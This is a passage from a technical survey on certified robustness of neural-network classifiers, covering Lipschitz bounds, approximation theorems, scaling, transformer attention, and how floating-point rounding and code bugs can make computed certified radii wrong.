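Huster and colleagues proved a limit for ReLU networks under l-infinity perturbations. Along a straight line through the input space, they add up the sizes of all the changes in the output's slope, plus the absolute slopes at the two ends. This sum is at most 2k, where k is the product of the layers' l-infinity norms, whatever the network's depth or width. For |a| the sum is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so k is at least 2, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1. For a zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine corners, the sum is 9 × 2 + 2 = 20, so k is at least 10 and the certified radii are at least ten times too small.

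They extend the result to l2 in one sentence, arguing that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its l-infinity norm. This is false, since the column matrix (1, 1)ᵀ has an l-infinity norm of 1 and a spectral norm of √2.

The l2 limit comes from the theorem of Anil and colleagues described earlier, which shows that ReLU networks with spectral norms of at most 1 cannot compute |a| exactly. A deep network can still come close on a bounded range of inputs. It can place the number line in a plane and use each layer to bend the negative half while the positive half stays straight. Each layer rotates the plane and applies a ReLU to one coordinate, which flattens part of the plane. A bias keeps the other coordinate positive, so its ReLU has no effect. If each of n layers bends the negative half by 180/n degrees, it ends up on top of the positive half, as |a| requires. Each bend also multiplies the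 length of the negative half by the cosine of the angle, so the slope on that side is −0.61 with 10 layers and −0.95 with 100, instead of −1.

Anil and colleagues found the same slow improvement with depth when they trained networks to approximate cones of slope 1 in 128 dimensions. The best possible score was 1. ReLU networks scored 0.51 with three layers and 0.60 with seven, MaxMin networks scored 0.87 and 0.95, and networks that sort each whole layer scored 1.00 at both depths.

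The approximation theorem for GroupSort networks assumes a closed and bounded set of inputs. The proof places two networks side by side and sorts their outputs, which gives the maximum and minimum of the two functions. Suppose a family of 1-Lipschitz functions is closed under these two operations and, for any two points, contains a function that takes any two values the constraint allows there. Then the family can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output as closely as desired.

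The theorem limits the sum of absolute weights in each row after the first layer. Placing networks side by side satisfies that limit but can violate a limit on the spectral norm. For example, stacking the row (1, 0) on a copy of itself gives a matrix with spectral norm √2. Anil and colleagues therefore left the spectral norm case open, although in practice they found no function that GroupSort networks with capped spectral norms failed to approximate.

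*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* proves the corresponding theorem for residual ReLU networks. The theorem requires the network as a whole to be 1-Lipschitz, but does not limit the norm of the first linear map, which lifts the input to more dimensions. One of its proofs uses this map to compute every linear piece of the function, one per row. For 100 nearly parallel pieces of slope 1, the map has a spectral norm of nearly 10, so the product bound would give radii nearly ten times too small. The theorem does not cover practical networks, which do limit this norm.

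A second theorem in the same paper limits every layer explicitly and needs layers only three neurons wider than the input dimension, or 3,075 neurons for CIFAR-10. The network carries a copy of the input and adds one linear piece at a time, so its depth grows with the number of pieces. The paper reports no training experiments, so it does not show whether gradient descent would find such networks.

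These theorems cover networks with one output, whereas a CIFAR-10 classifier has ten. The residual paper extends its first result to several outputs, but the approximating networks need not be 1-Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues say the general case is unknown.

Using a separate network for each class would avoid this gap. Suppose each class's score is the signed distance to the edge of that class's region. At a distance d from the nearest other region, the winning score is d and the closest rival's is −d, so the margin is 2d. Each score changes by at most the distance moved, so the margin shrinks by at most twice that distance, and the certified radius is exactly d. The single-output theorems are therefore enough in principle, and the open problem matters only for a single network that shares its layers between classes, as almost all practical classifiers do.

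### How the loss trades accuracy for radius

Béthune and colleagues attribute the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to the loss, not the architecture, because rescaling a network's scores can make it 1-Lipschitz without changing its accuracy. They support this mainly with proofs. They ran their toy experiments only once and acknowledge that 1-Lipschitz networks are difficult to train.

A small example shows how the settings work. Suppose nine images of one class surround a tenth image of another class, each at a distance of 1 from it. The network has a single 1-Lipschitz score, whose size is the certified radius. If the network labels all ten images correctly, the radii of the tenth image and any one of the nine add up to at most 1, but if it mislabels the tenth, the nine can have radii above 1. The table shows the scores that minimise the total offset and temperature loss.

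| Offset | Temperature | Radius of the nine images | Tenth image | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 0.3 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.62 | correct, radius 0.38 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.81 | correct, radius 0.19 | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.21 | wrong | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.47 | wrong | 90 | 90 | 90 |

With a small offset and a low temperature, the nine images soon have enough margin and stop affecting the solution, so the network can also fit the tenth. Raising the offset to 1 sets a target that the two classes cannot both meet, and the solution favors the larger group. Raising the temperature has a similar effect even with a small offset, because extra margin on the nine images keeps reducing the loss long after they pass the offset.

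None of the four settings is best at every radius, so Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for radii of 36/255 and 1. For the same reason, comparing two architectures trained with different losses gives only weak evidence about the architectures.

Few CIFAR-10 images have a differently labelled neighbour as close as the one in this example. In real training, the conflict probably arises because the network must also label new images, so it can't just fit a separate cone around each training image. More training data could therefore ease the conflict.

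### Robust overfitting and the value of more data

The small networks that Huster and colleagues studied in 2018 underfitted, but today's large networks can overfit. The larger LipNeXt did so on CIFAR-10 when trained without generated images. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the small data set, which may be only part of the explanation. CIFAR-100 also has 50,000 training images, divided among 100 classes, yet the larger network did better on it at every radius. It also did better at every radius on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. This kind of overfitting may begin only when a network can already give most training images a large margin, which is harder with more classes.

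Generated images also help on CIFAR-100, but the gain does not keep growing with the radius as it does on CIFAR-10. For the LipNeXt with 256 million parameters, the gain is between 4.7 and 7.1 points across the radii.

According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found in 2025 that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with the logarithm of the number of training images, by about 5 percent per doubling. If this means percentage points, going from 59 to 79 percent would take four doublings, from 50,000 images to 800,000, and the next five points would take another 800,000. At that rate, the 9.2 points that LipNeXt gained from generated images at radius 72/255 correspond to slightly less than two doublings.

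The logarithmic trend must eventually flatten because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent. Brau and colleagues also doubt that data augmentation can scale indefinitely. They cite Bartoldson and colleagues' work on adversarial training, which provides no certificates. The best CIFAR-10 network in that work reached 74 percent accuracy under attack after training on 300 million generated images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues' fitted trend levels off at about 90 percent, and reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

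### Do larger networks keep improving?

In Hu and colleagues' width tests on ImageNet, described earlier, each doubling of the number of parameters added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, and this gain has shown no downward trend so far.

Most of this improvement came from classifying more images correctly. Ordinary accuracy rose from 40.5 to 51.7 percent, while the share of correctly classified images that also had a certificate at radius 1 rose only from 57 to 58 percent. On CIFAR-10 with generated images, doubling LipNeXt to 512 million parameters likewise added 4.5 points of ordinary accuracy but less than one point of certified accuracy at the two larger radii.

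Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 on the full ImageNet data set. At that rate, it would need about nine more doublings, or more than a trillion parameters, to match the 34.6 percent reached by a smoothed classifier trained with noise. Extrapolating this far from one doubling is very uncertain, but increasing size alone looks like an inefficient way to close the gap.

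Training on more data may be a more efficient way to raise certified accuracy than using a larger model. Generated images added 3.1 points to BRONet's certified accuracy at radius 36/255, more than three times the gain from doubling LipNeXt's size. Hu and colleagues leave training LipNeXt on larger image collections to future work.

### Why transformers are hard to certify

Most very large networks are transformers, but their standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer takes a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers representing a word or image patch, and replaces each token with a weighted average of all of them. Softmax turns the dot products between tokens into the weights, which are positive and add up to 1.

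The problem comes from the tokens entering self-attention twice, once in the dot products and once in the average. Softmax is not the cause, since Luo and colleagues show that its Lipschitz constant is only 1/2, correcting an earlier published value of 1.

If two tokens are the single numbers 0 and T, the dot products of the first token with itself and with the second are both 0, so both weights are 1/2 and the first token's output is T/2. Raising the first token slightly, to δ, makes its dot product with the second δT, which increases the second token's weight by about δT/4. That weight multiplies T, so the output rises by about (T²/4 + 1/2) × δ. The slope grows without limit as T increases, from 25.5 at T = 10 to 2,500.5 at T = 100, so no constant bounds it for all inputs.

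Limiting the length of the tokens bounds the slope, but the bound grows with the square of the maximum length. Kim and colleagues (2021) replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens. A distant token gets almost no weight, and in the two-token example the slope never exceeds about 1.3, however large T is. But Brau and colleagues note that the bound for this kind of attention gets worse as the number of tokens grows.

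The other parts of a transformer also limit the gain. If attention has a Lipschitz constant of 1.3, the residual sum alone raises the bound for each block to 2.3, and the product over twelve blocks is 2.3¹², about 22,000. ResNet-56 has the same problem. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard variance, has a slope that grows without limit as the token's variance approaches zero. LipsFormer, a 2023 design by Qi and colleagues, replaces the dot product, the normalisation and the plain residual sum with bounded versions.

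As far as Brau and colleagues know, none of these designs has brought the certified radii of transformers close to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz constraints on transformers more useful for stabilising training than for certification. Pethick's experiment with the Muon optimiser does not change this, because its network had no attention and its radii were tiny. LipNeXt has useful radii and borrows from transformer design, but it uses shifts instead of attention.

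### What an l2 radius leaves out

Even a much larger l2 radius would not cover many of the changes that matter in practice. Brightening a CIFAR-10 picture by a tenth of the brightness range moves it an l2 distance of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5. Huster and colleagues found that about one picture in twenty is less than 4.58 from a picture of another class. A classifier that labels both pictures correctly must change its answer somewhere between them, so its radius there is below 4.58. An l2 certificate for such a picture therefore cannot include the brighter version, although a person could easily label it.

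Patches raise the same difficulty. An attacker who puts a small sticker on an object can change a few pixels completely. A change from black to white has an l2 length of √12 ≈ 3.5 in a patch of 2 by 2 pixels and 8.7 in a patch of 5 by 5. Two differently labelled pictures at a distance of 4.58 cannot both have certified radii above 2.29, so l2 certificates cannot cover even the smaller patch for both. The l2 ball around a picture includes every way of spreading a change over the pixels, and most of these do not resemble stickers or changes in lighting.

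Semantic changes, such as a different viewpoint or an object partly blocking the subject, are harder still. They can alter most of the pixels without changing the correct label, and pixel distance does not distinguish them from a change of subject.

Brau and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz argument works for any measure of distance, not only distance between pixels, if we can bound how fast the scores change with it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) applied it to text, using a version of the Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. They bound each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to this distance, and one forward pass then gives a number of edits that provably cannot change the prediction. For photographs, it is hard to find a distance that is small for harmless changes, large for changes of subject,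 and simple enough to bound through every layer.

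## Can a computed radius be wrong?

The proofs behind certified radii use exact real numbers, but a computer stores a limited number of digits, rounds after almost every operation and has to stop iterative calculations at some point. Programs also contain bugs. Any of these can make the computed radius larger than the robust radius, even though the theorem is correct.

### Bounding the spectral norm from above

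In the Lipschitz radius M/(√2 L), a value of L that is too small makes the radius too large. A program therefore needs an upper bound on each layer's spectral norm. The usual power method gives a lower bound, because it measures how much W stretches one vector, and the spectral norm is the largest stretch over all vectors.

Gram iteration, which Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, approaches the norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never below the largest one. Replacing W with WᵀW squares every singular value, and repeating this step gives the bound

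(σ₁^m + σ₂^m + …)^(1/m),

where m starts at 2 and doubles at each step. The largest singular value soon dominates the sum.

The table shows both methods on the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose spectral norm is 3. The power method starts from the vector (1, −0.8).

| Steps | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.048 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.236 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.984 | 3.00006 |
| 3 | 2.9998 | 3.000000004 |

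Suppose output weights (0.707, 0.707) follow this matrix. At the input (1, 1), the score is 4.24 and the robust radius is 1.41. One step of the power method estimates the spectral norm as 2.236, which gives a radius of 4.24/2.236 = 1.90. This is too large, because the point (−0.3, −0.3) is only 1.84 away and has a negative score. One step of Gram iteration gives a radius that also rounds to 1.41 but is very slightly below the true value. From the starting vector (1, −1), the power method would estimate the norm as 1 at every step, because that vector has no component in the direction that W stretches most.

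In Delattre and colleagues' test, Gram iteration converged in fewer than 12 steps, while the power method had not converged after 2,000. But each Gram step multiplies whole matrices, and the entries grow so fast that the program has to rescale them. It must undo the rescaling at the end, or the result is no longer an upper bound. Delattre and colleagues later extended the method to convolutions with zero padding.

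Good conditioning limits the error of the power method, because its estimate always lies between the smallest and largest singular values. If all singular values lie between 0.99 and 1.01, the estimate is at most 2 percent too low. Across 20 such layers, though, the errors could still make the computed radius about 50 percent too large. Gram iteration converges most slowly when all singular values are equal. With 512 equal values, its estimate starts at 22.6 times the true value, but after 12 steps it is less than 0.1 percent too high.

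### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) present a program that computes Lipschitz radii and prove that its code is correct, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The program stores numbers as exact fractions and computes the norms by Gram iteration. To keep the fractions short, it cuts them off after 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the lost part to the result.

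They also found three flaws in the published certification code for GloRo, the training method with an extra "not certified" class. The code added a small constant to avoid dividing by zero in the power method, which made the computed norms too small for layers with small weights. It also skipped any rival class whose score equalled the top score, so it certified a tie at every radius. For extremely small weights, rounding produced a Lipschitz constant of zero, which made every radius infinite.

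Tobler and colleagues demonstrated the first flaw on a digit classifier with no robustness training. They rescaled two of its layers in a way that left its predictions and its true Lipschitz bound practically unchanged. GloRo's code then gave a certified accuracy of 98.42 percent at an l2 radius of 1.58. For 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, they found adversarial examples within that radius even though the code had certified the image.

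The flaws had little effect on networks trained in the intended way, where the verified program and GloRo's code differed by at most 0.3 percentage points in the share of test images they certified. The flaws are mainly a danger when a network's supplier wants it to look robust.

The verified program needed 17 minutes to compute the norms of a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, and 19 hours for a small CIFAR-10 network. After that, each image took about 8 milliseconds. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and its proof assumes that the network itself computes without rounding.

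### Rounding inside the network

Most networks run in float32, a number format with 24 binary digits of precision, or about seven decimal digits. Rounding errors can make a certified radius wrong, even though Lipschitz bounds are usually loose. For each of the three image classifiers from the 2025 study, Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found pairs of inputs that were closer together than the certified radius but had different labels. These radii were at most about two millionths, which is too small to matter in practice. At the usual test radii, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found no such pair.

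An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors larger. Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and made the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz bound ignores biases, so the certificates stay the same. But float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding one million to 0.3 and subtracting it again gives 0.3125.

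The altered network was still 98.33 percent accurate, and the verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the radius that the network labeled differently. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network, with four million instead of one million, led to 370 false certificates, 7.9 percent of those issued. The search may have missed other false certificates.

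A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this. The same rounding turns 0.281 into 0.25 and 0.282 into 0.3125, so the output jumps by 0.0625 when the input changes by 0.001. Inputs much closer together can produce the same jump, so the rounded network has no useful Lipschitz constant.

Murray's method keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bounds the distance between the rounded and exact results. Let D be the largest possible error in a layer's input, r the largest possible length of that input and n its number of coordinates. The error after the layer is at most about

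‖W‖ × D + n × u × ‖|W|‖ × r,

where u is the relative rounding error of one operation, 2⁻²⁴ in float32, and |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The first term is the old error, stretched by the layer, and the second is the new rounding error. Smaller terms cover biases and numbers close to zero. Since r allows for the perturbation, the bound holds everywhere within the radius ε. A separate check rules out numbers too large for the format.

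The program certifies an image if, for every rival class,

computed margin > L ε + E₁ + E₂.

L limits how fast the margin over that rival can change. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original image, and E₂ bounds it at any perturbed image.

The table shows certified accuracy in percent. HIGGS contains particle-physics measurements, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters. The last column also uses a run in float64, a format with 53 binary digits of precision, to replace some worst-case values with measured ones.

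| Data set | l2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, assuming exact arithmetic | Certified in float32 | Certified in float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.40 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.10 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 83.07 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 83.59 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |
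| HIGGS | 0.1 | 71.91 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.74 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

Accounting for rounding lowers certified accuracy by less than four points on five of the six data sets. On CIFAR-10, it lowers certified accuracy by more than half, and measurements recover somewhat more than half of that loss. The rounding bound grows with the length of the input, and a CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as long as the radius of 0.141. The network for 62 characters has the same hidden layers, but its inputs are only 35 times as long as its radius, and it loses less than one point.

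The method certifies the same number of images in float64 as in exact arithmetic, but none in float16, which has 11 binary digits of precision.

Murray also runs Gram iteration in float64 and adds a proven bound on its rounding error. This cuts the time to compute the CIFAR-10 norms from 19 hours to about 20 seconds. A proof checker has confirmed the theory, but the Python program itself has not been proven correct.

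Orthogonal weights have ‖W‖ = 1, so they don't amplify the error from earlier layers, but each layer can still add a large rounding error. For a random orthogonal matrix with 512 columns, ‖|W|‖ is about 18, much as with interval bounds. For a CIFAR-10 image passing through ten such layers in float32, the formula bounds the error at about 0.16. With an orthogonal output layer, E₁ and E₂ then add up to about 0.45, more than twice the margin of 0.2 that a 1-Lipschitz network needs for a radius of 36/255. The actual rounding errors are probably far smaller, but a proof for such a network would need float64 or a tighter analysis. The problem is worse in 16-bit formats like the one LipNeXt uses in training.

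### Rounding in verifiers

Interval bounds and branch and bound have the same two problems: rounding in the network and rounding in the verifier. Murray reports that Jia and Rinard first obtained false certificates from complete verifiers in 2021, by choosing inputs almost exactly ε from the decision boundary. Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable because their answers leave no margin for rounding error.

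Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked computed radii by searching the representable points just inside each radius for one with a different label. The attack succeeded on more than half of the inputs for random linear classifiers, whose radius has an exact formula, and on up to 15 percent for a neural network on handwritten digits. For these rates, they treated a perturbation as inside the radius if its length, computed with ordinary rounding, was at most the radius. The rates were lower but not zero when they used a guaranteed upper bound on the length instead.

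Rounding error grows with the number of inputs and operations, so subtracting a small safety margin from every radius isn't a sound repair. Attacks still succeeded against some radii after 0.1 was subtracted. The proposed repair is rounded interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval and always rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. With two decimal places, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.33 to 0.34, and three times that is 0.99 to 1.02, which contains the exact answer, 1. The program then reports the lower end of the radius's interval.

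PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 verification competition, uses rounded intervals for its own calculations. Murray lists the winner, α,β-CROWN, among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic throughout.

A few verifiers also account for rounding in the network, but they can lose most of their certificates as a result. ERAN, an older verifier based on linear bounds, reached a certified accuracy of 41.26 percent on Murray's CIFAR-10 network when it ignored float32 rounding, but only 0.02 percent in its float32 mode. Murray's modified version, which deliberately undercounts the rounding, reached 3.00 percent. ERAN adds a rounding allowance for every multiplication, and these allowances compound through the network.

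### Noise on a grid

Randomised smoothing assumes that the noise can take any real value. Suppose a program instead rounds the noise to one decimal place before adding it. Every noisy copy of the input 0 is then a multiple of 0.1, while noisy copies of 0.05 never are. A base classifier that answers "positive" on multiples of 0.1 and "negative" everywhere else will therefore answer "positive" for every copy of 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around 0. That radius is wrong, because the classifier answers "negative" for every copy of 0.05.

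Real programs round much more finely, but the set of possible sums still depends on the input. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) presents a simple classifier that gets wrong certificates for this kind of reason, and proposes a sound procedure. Trained networks are unlikely to depend on such patterns by accident, but the theorem is stated for every base classifier, including one that an attacker supplies.

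The example also suggests that rounding to a fixed grid can avoid the error. Rounding the sum of the input and the noise does not invalidate the certificate, because this rounding counts as part of the base classifier, as a denoiser does. If the inputs already lie on the grid, as 8-bit images do, rounding the noise gives the same result as rounding the sum. The certificate is then valid for every perturbed image on the grid, provided the program draws the noise accurately enough.

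Smoothing certificates can also fail by chance, even in exact arithmetic. To make all 10,000 CIFAR-10 certificates valid at once with a probability of at least 0.999, we can divide the usual failure allowance of 0.001 per image by 10,000. This reduces the largest radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.60σ with 100,000 unanimous votes. Certifying one image repeatedly and keeping the best result can raise the failure probability, to about 2 percent with 20 attempts.

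### What to check before trusting a radius

1. Which norm does the radius use? On CIFAR-10, an l2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.65/255.
2. How did the program scale the input? Many programs subtract the average brightness and divide by the standard deviation. If they divide by 0.25, a radius of 0.56 in the scaled units is only 0.14 in units where brightness runs from 0 to 1. If each colour has its own divisor, multiplying the radius by the smallest one is safe. The radius of 0.1 for HIGGS is also in standardised units, so nobody can compare it with an image radius.
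3. Does the proof cover the number format and software that will run the network? Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used library, replaces extremely small float32 numbers with zero, which departs from the standard rounding rules and needs slightly larger error terms. Szász and colleagues showed in 2025 that even the order in which a program adds numbers can trigger hidden behaviour in a maliciously built network.
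4. How did the program bound the spectral norms? A power-method estimate is not a proof, however many steps it took. Weights that are orthogonal by design also need an upper bound on the finished matrices, because truncated series and rounding can push singular values above 1. For convolutions, the bound has to match the padding.
5. Is the guarantee deterministic or probabilistic? Lipschitz and interval radii don't depend on chance. A smoothing radius needs a stated failure probability and number of samples, and it applies to the smoothed classifier. If a second network predicted the votes, the guarantee may hold only on average over inputs, or not at all.
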